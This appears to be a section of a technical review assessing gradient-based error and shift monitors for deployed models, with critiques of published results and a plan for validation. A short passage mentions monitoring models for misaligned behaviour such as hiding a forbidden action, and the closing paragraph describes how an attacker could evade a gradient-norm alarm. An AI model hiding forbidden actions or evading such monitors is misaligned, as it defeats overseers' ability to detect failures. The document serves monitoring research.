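Liew and colleagues tested EPGS on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems). They labelled answers as right or wrong using either BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference, or SQuAD-F1, which counts the words they share. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with BERTScore labels, and in six of them with SQuAD-F1 labels.

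The averages over the 12 combinations show how much the choice of label matters. Length-normalised entropy measures the model's uncertainty per token, and discrete semantic entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that only counts answers. Effective Rank measures how many directions the model's internal activations occupy.

| Score | BERTScore labels | SQuAD-F1 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.650 | 0.679 |
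| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.781 |
| Effective Rank | 0.748 | 0.777 |
| EPGS | 0.806 | 0.775 |

EPGS's lead of 0.06 over the two stronger alternatives becomes a tie when the labels are based on SQuAD-F1. Liew and colleagues attribute this to SQuAD-F1 penalising correct paraphrases. That may be right, but the other scores all improved under the same labels. EPGS's advantage over length-normalised entropy is more robust, since it held in all 12 combinations with either kind of label.

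In a second test, focused on confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the model was highly consistent, whether right or wrong. EPGS was the best method on all six combinations they tried, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.12 on SQuAD to 0.005 on Natural Questions with Llama 3.

Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.76 on these questions. If all five answers to every question had the same meaning, the entropy would always be zero and its AUROC exactly 0.5. Either the filter let some disagreement through or the entropy was computed from different samples, so the subset is a weaker test of confident errors than it appears.

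### Does EPGS measure sharpness?

The theoretical argument for EPGS has a gap. It assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss for its own answer, where the gradient without noise is zero. But calculating the score involves multiplying by the length of that gradient, so every answer would then score zero. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the noisy gradient, which a sharp region can satisfy even if the gradient is small.

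The noise is too large for an argument that assumes small changes. At the default setting, it is about 8 times as large as the embeddings for Llama 2, 14 times for Llama 3 and 47 times for Mistral. That much noise probably makes the question unreadable to the model. If so, EPGS may measure how much the gradient depends on having the question at all, which is not curvature but could still be a useful signal of an error.

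Liew and colleagues also report that performance varies by less than 2% as the noise level changes a thousandfold. This holds for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, but Llama 2's AUROC on SQuAD ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, and the default setting did worst of the four they tried.

A small experiment with Llama 3 measured curvature directly, on 50 facts and 50 confident errors from TriviaQA. The largest curvature was on average 2.5 times higher for the errors, and its correlation with EPGS was 0.855. The model gave every selected answer a probability above 80%, but curvature in the final layer contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.16 at a probability of 80% to 0.0099 at 99%. If the model was even slightly less confident in the errors than in the facts, that could explain the 2.5-fold difference. Matching the two groups on probability would show whether it does.

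Two of the other experiments matter more for anyone building a monitor, and the first tested which layer's gradients to use. Image researchers mostly got their best results from the final classification layer, whose gradient norm takes almost no extra computation. For text, computing EPGS from the final layer lowered its average AUROC over the 12 combinations from 0.81 to 0.62. The useful signal was in the transformer block before it, and computing that block's gradients requires a backward pass.

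The second concerns dilution, which lowered the score of the sentence about Sydney. When Liew and colleagues included every token of the answer instead of only the entity, Llama 2's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.61 on Natural Questions, where answers are often full sentences. It fell by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA, where answers are short. Restricting the loss to the entity solves the problem for factual questions but doesn't work for answers without one, such as essays or code.

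### Gradients for a reply the model did not give

Using the same target for every question avoids the problem of answer length. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computes the gradient for a fixed reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", whatever the model answers. It does this separately for each layer and keeps only the gradient's direction, because the magnitude fluctuates for reasons unrelated to correctness.

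The method needs labelled questions both to build reference directions and to train a small classifier. In each layer, it averages the gradients separately for questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, which gives three reference directions. For a new question, it computes the cosine between the gradient and each reference, so a model with 30 layers yields 90 numbers. The classifier then turns these numbers into a prediction.

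Kamat and colleagues tested 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, gradients separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's confidence and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. The AUROC for gradients was 0.07 or 0.08 higher than for confidence in every model. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with accuracies of 94% to 99% across four datasets.

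Because the reply is fixed, the gradient depends on the question and not on the model's answer. If a model sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney" to the same question, both answers get the same score. This did not affect Kamat and colleagues' results, because they used deterministic generation, which gives one answer per question. For a chatbot that samples its answers, the score could flag hard questions but could not show which answers to them were bad.

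The results by layer also suggest that the classifier partly learns which questions are hard. Kamat and colleagues report that the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal, since using them alone keeps 98% to 99% of the full accuracy. But using only the first five layers keeps 96% to 97%. With Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy was 75.1% for the last five layers, 74.0% for the first five and 76.2% for all layers. Either end of the network therefore contains almost all of the signal, a pattern that features such as a question's topic could produce.

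The comparison with other trained detectors is less informative than it could be. Kamat and colleagues conclude that gradients contain information that activations lack, since a classifier trained on last-layer activations scored 0.69 to 0.77. However, that classifier used one layer, while their gradient-based classifier used all of them. It also did worse than plain confidence on every model, although the paper's text states the opposite, so it is probably a weak activation-based classifier.

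### Spread across directions

A gradient's shape can also provide a signal that ignores its overall size. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, measure how many directions the gradient of each layer effectively occupies. They express the gradient in terms of the layer's activations for each token and find its strength along n perpendicular directions, from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest, λₙ. One version of their measure, called the stable rank, is

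stable rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) ÷ λ₁

Strengths of 4, 4 and 4 give a stable rank of 3, while strengths of 4, 0 and 0 give 1. The stable rank equals the number of strengths divided by the ratio of the largest strength to the mean. This makes it mathematically close to the tail ratio, but it compares directions within one gradient, whereas the tail ratio compares inputs.

Wang and colleagues divide the stable rank of each layer's gradient by that of its activations, and feed the ratios to a classifier trained on labelled questions. One version of the method is computed before the model answers and uses the entropy of the next token as its loss. The other uses the model's own answer as the target and squares each strength in the formula. The labels record whether the model usually gets a question right over several attempts, so both versions predict whether it can answer the question more than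 whether a particular answer is wrong.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on six datasets, including multiple-choice exams and mathematics. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. Align-P is an earlier classifier trained on activations.

| Dataset | Output entropy | Align-P | GRADE before answering | GRADE with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
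| TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The version that uses the answer beats output entropy for every model on every dataset. Its advantage over the version that uses only the question is largest on problems that need several steps of reasoning, which makes sense because mistakes in the working don't appear in the question.

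Performance dropped clearly when Wang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a threshold on a single ratio, whether the average ratio or that of the middle or last layer. Answerable and unanswerable questions have overlapping typical ratios but differ in how the ratio changes from layer to layer. This result is discouraging for any monitor that relies on one scale-free number, even though it concerns a different ratio.

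Other researchers train hallucination detectors on the skewness, or asymmetry, of the cosines between a model's weight matrices and their gradient updates. They also train on how far each update would rotate the matrix's main directions. Like the stable rank, these features describe structure within one gradient. A heavy tail of gradient norms across a window of answers could occur with or without that structure.

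### Unusual tokens within an answer

The best test of whether a tail carries information comes from token entropies, which need no gradient. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that averaging the entropy over an answer discards useful information, since one very uncertain token may be the one that matters. Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines the mean with the maximum:

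score = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

F(h) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is at most h. If the mean entropy is at the 70th percentile of the reference tokens and the maximum is at the 99th, the score is 0.83.

They ran 80 experiments, combining ten models with eight question-answering datasets, and used a language model to label 500 answers in each. Of 44 ways to summarise the entropies, the combination of mean and maximum had the best average rank. This is direct evidence that the maximum adds information that the mean lacks.

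The gain is small, however. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the new score beats length-normalised entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its AUROC is higher by an average of 0.0045 across all 16. Each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.02.

Answer length probably limits how much the maximum can add. If token entropies are independent, F of the maximum averages T/(T + 1) for a correct answer with T tokens, which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.99 for 100. In a long answer, this value is already close to 1 and an error can hardly raise it, so the ranking depends on the mean. In a very short answer, the mean and the maximum are nearly equal. Scores that use F are also not fully comparable between answers of different lengths, because a longer correct answer has a higher expected maximum.

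Villani and colleagues present a second piece of evidence that the shape of the distribution matters. They pooled the tokens of correct answers and, separately, those of hallucinations, and found that the two distributions differed significantly in 72 of 80 experiments. After they subtracted the means, the distributions differed significantly in all 80.

Removing the difference in means surprisingly makes the distributions easier to tell apart, probably because many tokens have an entropy close to zero. For example, if 70% of tokens in correct answers and 60% in hallucinations have an entropy of 0, and the rest have 1, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.10, which is also the median gap in the paper. Subtracting the means, 0.3 and 0.4, separates the two clusters of zeros and raises the gap to 0.60. The test therefore shows that hallucinations do more than shift every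 entropy by the same amount, but such a uniform shift was already unlikely because entropy can't fall below zero. The test doesn't show that the tail helps once the mean is known.

Even a strong result for entropies would not transfer directly to gradients. With the model's own answer as the target, the output term of a token's gradient depends mainly on the probability of the chosen token, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the rest and 3.0 when 100 tokens share it equally. The L1 output term is 1 in both cases, so a token with unusual entropy may have an ordinary gradient.

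The Calibrated Entropy Score is used to find an unusual token within one answer, whereas a tail ratio over a window is used to find unusual answers among many. None of the methods above connects the two, but an operator could do so by recording the largest token gradient in each answer and examining the distribution of these values across the window, with some correction for answer length.

### When the questions change

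A monitor has to work on questions unlike those used to design it, and some internal measures fail badly at this. Liew and colleagues tested their methods on TruthfulQA as well as TriviaQA. The table shows averages for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Eigenscore, like Effective Rank, is a geometric measure of the model's activations, and P(False) is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is false.

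| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| P(False) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Effective Rank | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Eigenscore | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| EPGS | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Effective Rank and Eigenscore fall below chance. An AUROC of 0.37 means that correct answers usually get higher suspicion scores than false ones, so an operator who had checked these scores on trivia would tend to flag correct answers and miss false ones. One possible reason is that a popular myth has a standard wording while the truth can be phrased in many ways, so the model's activations would vary less when it repeats the myth. EPGS also gets worse, but false answers still tend to score higher than correct ones.

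Input length also varies between uses, and normalisation reduces its effect on the measures. Wang and colleagues correlated each measure with input length on HotpotQA questions that the model could not answer even with retrieved documents. The correlation was 0.59 for the rank of the activations, 0.36 for the stable rank of the gradient and 0.18 for the ratio of the two. In a linear fit, length therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in activation rank but only 3% in the ratio.

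This seems to help the classifier work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on long inputs and tested it on short ones, and the reverse, then did the same for questions with and without retrieved documents. Across three datasets, GRADE had a higher AUROC than Align-P in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference was on HotpotQA, where GRADE scored 0.84 and Align-P 0.67 when both were trained without documents and tested with them. Align-P did slightly better in two of the four TriviaQA tests.

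When training and test questions come from the same dataset, the version computed before the model answers does better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than the version that uses the answer. It lost much of that advantage when Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, where the version that uses the answer held up best. The advantage may come partly from learning what hard questions look like in a particular dataset.

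Kamat and colleagues describe their signal as domain-independent because accuracy was similar on all four of their datasets. That shows the method works after training on each kind of question. Determining whether a classifier trained on one kind also works on another requires a test like the one for GRADE.

A change of model is even harder to handle. In the earlier results on closed models, the relationship between the squared gradient norm and correctness held in three models but not in a fourth. A new version of a model would need a new calibration, and the alarm might have to trigger on the opposite side of its threshold.

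### Gradients against output scores

The methods differ in how much of their performance could come from something other than gradients.

| Method | Target | Gradient information | Trained on labelled questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | Own answer | Magnitude | Only to fit one score |
| EPGS | Entity in own answer | Magnitude and change of direction | No |
| Grad Detect | Fixed reply | Direction in each layer | Yes |
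| GRADE | Next-token entropy or own answer | Shape in each layer | Yes |

The squared norm, the measure closest to a per-sample gradient norm, performs worse than the output variance on both benchmarks. Someone who already has the token probabilities would gain little from computing it.

The other three methods beat simple output scores on most of the datasets where researchers compared them. For Grad Detect and GRADE, the comparison is uneven because it sets a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled questions against a raw confidence or entropy score. A fairer baseline would be the same classifier trained on the same labels, with the token probabilities, their entropies and the length of the answer as inputs. Training can make a large difference even without gradients. When Villani and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a regression on embeddings scored 0.86 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.73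 for length-normalised entropy. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the same regression scored only 0.56, compared with 0.67 for entropy.

EPGS has the strongest case for fairly outperforming an output score, because it uses no labels and beat length-normalised entropy in all 12 combinations under both labelling methods. Its lead was sometimes small, and with Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Natural Questions the two were level at 0.73. EPGS multiplies the gradient's magnitude by its change in direction, so these results don't show how well the gradient norm would perform alone.

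Comparing results across papers does not show which gradient method is best, because even the baseline scores differ. The AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA averages 0.55 in Grünefeld et al. and 0.73 in Liew et al. with BERTScore labels, and ranges from 0.74 to 0.81 in Kamat et al. The experiments used different models, labels and sampling. The gap of 0.26 between the lowest and highest scores is larger than the lead any of these gradient methods had over semantic entropy on the same dataset. The largest lead was about 0.23, for EPGS with Qwen 2.5 14B.

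## Validating a gradient statistic for production monitoring

AUROC summarizes a score's performance across all possible thresholds, but an alarm uses a single threshold. The alarm's usefulness also depends on how often the operator checks, how rare real failures are, and what people do after an alert.

### From a score to an alarm

Four steps turn a gradient statistic into an alarm:

1. Fix the definition. The operator writes down the layer, target, norm, window size and percentile convention, and whether a high or a low value triggers the alarm.
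2. Build a reference distribution. The operator computes the statistic on many windows from a period when labels confirmed that the network was working well.
3. Set a threshold, usually a quantile of the reference values.
4. Decide what follows an alert, such as labelling a sample, holding back answers or returning to an older model.

The statistic has to be defined first because there are many versions to choose from. Three layers, four targets, two norms, three window sizes and two directions give 144. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate, an average of 1.4 will raise a false alarm at each check. An engineer who searches all 144 for one that reacted to last month's failure will often find one, even if none of them works.

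The number of reference windows limits how low the false-alarm rate can be for an alarm that relies only on ranks. If K reference windows and a new one come from the same distribution, the new value is the highest with probability 1/(K + 1). The alarm can't have a lower false-alarm rate than this unless it never goes off. Daily and weekly cycles raise this minimum because they leave fewer comparable windows. An operator who compares Monday at 9 a.m. only with earlier Mondays at 9 a.m. collects 52 reference windows a year, so after one year the rate can't go below about 2%.

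### How often alerts would be wrong

A monitor that checks one window an hour with a 1% false-alarm rate makes 8,760 checks a year and raises about 88 false alarms even if the network never fails. Reducing that to one false alarm a year would require a rate of 0.011%. With a rank-based threshold, it would also require a full year of comparable reference windows.

The main difficulty in scoring individual requests is that most answers are correct. Suppose a model handles 1 million requests and gets 1% of them wrong. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 correct ones, so only about 14% of the answers it flags are wrong.

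| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |

These detection rates are optimistic. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity with 5% false positives corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96. No gradient method for language models had an average AUROC that high on any dataset in the previous section. At the same false-positive rate, EPGS's average of 0.81 corresponds to a sensitivity of about one third. If 1% of answers were wrong, only about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

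Alerts that are usually wrong can still be useful if they are easy to check. Someone who labels 100 requests flagged by the better detector finds 14 wrong answers on average, compared with one in 100 random requests from this model.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

These calculations treat sensitivity as a known constant, but a detector's sensitivity may differ from one kind of change to another. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, the estimate requires an assumption that determines how the new labels depend on the inputs.

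For example, suppose a classifier sees only whether a photograph shows an indoor or an outdoor scene, and answers "cat" for indoors and "fox" for outdoors. In the training data, half the animals are cats, and 90% of cats but only 30% of foxes are indoors. The classifier is right 80% of the time. In production, the share of indoor pictures rises from 60% to 84%, which could happen in two ways:

- People send more indoor pictures, but 75% of indoor pictures still show cats and 87.5% of outdoor ones still show foxes. Accuracy falls to 77%. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
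- Cats and foxes appear indoors as often as before, but 90% of the animals are now cats. Accuracy rises to 88%. This is label shift.

The inputs, outputs and label-free gradients can be identical whether accuracy has gone up or down, so a statistic computed from those gradients could reveal that the traffic has changed, but not which way accuracy has moved.

Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which some labels change at random but the inputs do not. Similarly, when a bank revises its definition of fraud, some answers that were correct become wrong. No statistic that depends only on the inputs and the network can detect this kind of change.

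*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. Without an assumption about how labels depend on inputs, no label-free method can guarantee that rate for every class while keeping the lists short enough to be useful.

Methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the labels stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time. For example, dust on a camera could hide an animal's ears, so that the same blurred picture could show a cat or a fox. The old relationship between pictures and labels would then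 no longer hold.

A label-free estimate can still be accurate when its assumption roughly holds. Garg and colleagues developed ATC, the confidence-threshold method that Xie and colleagues compared with GdScore. ATC sets the threshold so that the share of labelled validation images below the threshold equals the known error rate. It then uses the share of production images below the same threshold as the estimated error rate in production. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Replacing confidence with a per-sample gradient norm in this procedure would be an easy test of whether the norm adds anything.

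### Checking repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

Stronger guarantees are possible if labels eventually arrive, even late or for only some requests. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that an ordinary significance test is not enough, because repeating it as data arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation with nothing wrong, a test with a nominal 10% error rate kept to that rate when they applied it once, but when they repeated it after each new observation, the share of simulated runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

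One sequential test compares an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment, computed from labelled data, with a lower bound on its current error rate. The lower bound is updated as labels arrive and is constructed to hold at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. If the true rise in the error rate is within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level, however often the operator checks.

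Because this test measures errors, it can avoid flagging harmless changes. On CIFAR-10-C, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently caused a significant loss of performance. On MNIST, moving the digit within the image hurt performance the most, although people would have little trouble reading the moved digit.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a method that works like a betting game. For each new labelled input, they calculate a p-value, the share of reference errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the gambler's money by

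1.5 − p

which is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.55 for a p-value of 0.95. The average is 1 when nothing has changed, so the gambler has no way to expect a profit, and the probability of ever multiplying the original stake by 100 is at most 1%. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would be enough to do so and trigger an alarm. In practice, the method spreads the money over several bets.

The standard version of this game reacts to any change, so Prinster and colleagues add a second game that uses only the inputs. When the second game detects a change, the main game starts reweighting the reference data to resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the reweighted data still don't explain the errors. On CIFAR-10 images, the standard game raised an alarm at the mildest level of brightness corruption, even though more than half the images were clean. The reweighted game raised one only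 at the highest level, where 30% of the images were clean.

On three other datasets, the reweighted game needed an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect a harmful change, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The two tests look for different things, however. The betting game reacts to any change in the errors that reweighting cannot explain, whereas the slower test waits for evidence of a higher error rate. The game's guarantee also assumes that the weights are exactly right, although in practice a second model estimates them. (An early version of the underlying theorem omitted a necessary condition. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected it and report that their experiments are unaffected.)

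The game can also use a score that needs no labels, such as a per-sample gradient norm. It would then limit false alarms about changes in the inputs, with no guarantee about accuracy. The number of images needed to detect a change would depend heavily on the bet. Suppose dirty cameras supply 2% of images and all their norms are larger than those of clean images. A bet linear in p, like the one above but with the best possible stake, would need about 8,000 images to multiply the money by 100. A bet that multiplies the money by 2.98 when a norm exceeds the 99th percentile of the reference norms, and by 0.98 otherwise, would need about 360. This second bet is a sequential way to count images above a fixed threshold, and it needs neither a window nor division by the mean.

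### Harmful and harmless changes

A threshold set on reference data keeps false alarms rare only while traffic stays the same, which it seldom does for long. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how a gradient norm behaves when traffic changes. It compares GradNorm and 14 other signals with the paper's own monitor, CALD, on 14 changes in the data. Seven of these changes lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which the paper counts as harmful. The models were prior-fitted networks, which receive a table of labelled examples along with each new batch and classify the batch without further training.

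Each check used a batch of 128 inputs and a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data. The table averages the published detection rates over the seven changes of each kind. Nguyen and colleagues ran CALD on two models, TabICL and TabPFN.

| Signal | Harmful changes detected | Harmless changes ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 95% | 45% |
| Output entropy | 96% | 42% |
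| GradNorm | 86% | 42% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| CALD, TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

GradNorm did not beat confidence (the largest probability) on any harmful change. The gap was largest on Covertype, a forest-type dataset, where accuracy fell by 83.5 points. GradNorm missed 30% of those batches, while confidence and entropy missed none. GradNorm and confidence also raised an alarm on every batch of the Adult income data, even though accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

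CALD uses the direction of gradients as well as their size. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to do two things at once: classify some familiar labelled examples correctly, and contradict the network's original predictions on the incoming batch. If g_a and g_e are the gradients for these two aims and η is the learning rate, then

change in loss on the labelled examples per step ≈ −η × (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

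When the batch resembles the familiar examples, the two gradients oppose each other, so the last term is negative and the loss stays high. When the batch is very different, the gradients are nearly perpendicular and the loss falls, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

With 50 reference batches and a 5% threshold, the probability of a false alarm on unchanged data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This bound holds only if the learning rate is fixed in advance. For the main results, Nguyen and colleagues chose the rate for each dataset using data they knew had shifted, which also gave CALD an advantage over the other methods. They report similar average performance with a fixed rate. Their proof that the loss should be lower on shifted data applies only to extreme changes, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met its condition. But when they measured the gradients directly,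 they found the expected pattern on nine of the ten.

CALD's averages depend partly on how large a drop in accuracy counts as harmful. It raised an alarm on almost every batch of the Bank marketing data, where accuracy had dropped by 4.4 points. These alarms count as false in the table, but an operator who cares about a drop of that size would call them correct.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why such a monitor cannot perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. A change in the mix of inputs affects accuracy only if it moves traffic into or out of regions where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor reacts to movement anywhere. In one synthetic test, a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations did not trigger CALD, but one of 2.1 did.

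Other methods try to measure harm more directly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a model to estimate errors when labels are missing, and raises an alarm when the share of production inputs with a high estimated error increases significantly. A gradient norm could be one of that model's inputs. This would still require an assumption about the shift, again, because the error model has to work on the new traffic.

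### A system for predicting training failures

The nearest operational use of gradient statistics is in training, where they help engineers predict whether a run is about to crash. *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training* (Fatima, 2025) combines three signals in a score called the R-Metric: the rate of hardware errors, the variance of gradient norms across the processors that share the work, and sudden changes in validation loss.

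Fatima injected seven types of fault into training runs for four language models with 600 million to 1 billion parameters, and reports that the R-Metric detected every failure 250 to 260 steps before it became terminal. An alarm that went off when the gradient norm exceeded 100 detected none of them. In simulations, a gradient monitor caught every failure, but only 46% of its alerts were correct.

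The published formula is hard to reconcile with these results. Each signal has a value of 0.5 when it is at the median of its recent history, and the weights are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.70. A training step with all three signals at their medians therefore scores 0.625, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.57, yet Fatima reports alerts on only 0.6% of healthy steps. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would lower that score to 0.5, but the appendix tests weights scaled this way and reports a detection rate of 0% in every row.

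Even a fully convincing result for the R-Metric would not carry over to deployment. The metric gives its largest weight to validation loss, which requires correct answers that a production monitor lacks. It also predicts the collapse of a training run, in which each update changes the weights and a bad gradient can lead to a worse one. A deployed model normally has fixed weights and can give wrong answers indefinitely without this instability. Finally, each processor averages its gradients over a batch before the R-Metric compares them, which hides most of the variation between individual inputs.

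### Official guidance and laboratory practice

The latest US government guidance, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), contains no official standard for operators to apply. Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. From three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems are still at an early stage. The document mainly lists problems, including a lack of trusted standards for monitoring tools.

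The guidance divides monitoring into six categories. A gradient alarm would belong to functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. How often to check and how to respond to an alarm remain open questions. One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rao and colleagues also warn that good measures vary between uses and that monitoring can conflict with users' privacy. An operator could protect privacy by storing only each request's gradient norm, but then nobody could label the request later to check whether the alarm was right.

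They also describe limited access to a model's internals as an obstacle, but a laboratory that monitors its own models doesn't face it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models solve more problems without writing out the steps. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

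Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, such as an attempt to hide a forbidden action, which can occur even when a model's answers are accurate. The work supports looking inside a model, but it isn't evidence for gradients in particular, because activations are available without a backward pass.

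### What a convincing study would look like

A convincing study would start with a written plan that fixes the statistic's definition, its threshold and the conditions under which the researchers would abandon the statistic. The researchers would then split their data by type of change, for example using fog and blur to set the threshold and new cameras and unfamiliar animals to test it. A random split would put neighbouring windows from the same foggy afternoon into both halves, so the test would only show whether the statistic works on fog like that used to set the threshold.

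The study should test the statistic across several architectures and training runs. GradNorm's direction reversed on vision transformers, so success on convolutional networks does not show that a statistic will work on other architectures. Retraining each network with several random seeds would show whether the threshold varies between training runs.

To justify computing gradients, the statistic must also improve failure detection when added to signals that need less compute, such as confidence, entropy and feature size. Researchers could test this by fitting one detector on those signals and another on the same signals plus the gradient statistic. At the same false-alarm rate, the second should detect more failures among the held-out types of change.

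A small labelled audit is another strong alternative to a gradient statistic. Suppose the normal error rate is 2%, and an operator labels 200 random requests and raises an alarm if the model got ten or more wrong. The false-alarm rate is below 1%, and the audit has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. But it has only about an 8% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, the effect of four dirty cameras out of 200 in the earlier example.

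A gradient statistic might be most useful for such small faults, because auditors could use it to choose which images to label. If the largest norms come from the dirty cameras, where half the answers are wrong, labelling 20 of those images would reveal about ten errors. A fair study would therefore compare random audits with audits of the same size that focus on images with unusual gradients.

Natural failures are too rare to validate a gradient statistic fully, so researchers would have to introduce faults deliberately. They should also test harmless changes and at least one fault that they expect the statistic to miss.

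| Planted change | Effect on accuracy | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| One camera in 50 becomes dirty | Small fall | Alarm that points to that camera's images |
| Every camera becomes dirty | Large fall | Alarm |
| More images that the network gets wrong with over 99% confidence | Fall | Alarm, though predicted-label gradients will probably miss it |
| More night-time images that the network handles well | None | No alarm |
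| Labels change while the images stay the same | Fall | None possible without new labels |

If the statistic appears to detect the change in the last row, something is wrong with the experiment. The labels may have leaked into the calculation, or the images may have changed too.

The next stage would be a silent trial on live traffic. The monitor records its alerts without showing them to anyone, so that people's reactions don't change the outcome. Once the delayed labels arrive, researchers compare the alerts with the actual error rate. They need labels for a random sample of all requests, because labelling only the flagged ones would hide every failure the monitor missed.

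The trial should count separate incidents, not windows. A camera that stays dirty for a week produces 168 bad hourly windows but only one independent test of whether the monitor detects dirty cameras. A trial with few incidents also leaves the miss rate uncertain. Even if a monitor detects all ten incidents in a trial, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Reasonable grounds for rejecting the statistic would be:

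- it detects no more held-out failures than the cheaper signals at the same false-alarm rate;
- it produces more than twice the planned number of false alarms during the silent trial;
- its direction reverses between retrained copies of the same network.

Passing the trial would validate the alarm for only one version of one model. In the earlier example, doubling the final layer's weights raised the tail ratio from 25 to 49 without changing any prediction, and an ordinary update could have a similar effect. After each update, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs, build a new reference distribution and plant the same faults again.

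If people have a motive to deceive the model, the study also needs inputs designed to look normal. An attacker with access to the weights can search for an input that produces the desired wrong answer and an ordinary gradient norm. An attacker without the weights can still exploit the tail ratio. In the camera example, the ratio was 48 when 2% of images had large gradients and 5 when 20% did. An attacker responsible for the 2% could hide them from an alarm that triggers above 10 by sending enough odd but harmless images to bring the total to 20%. Those extra images would raise a simple count of images with large gradients.
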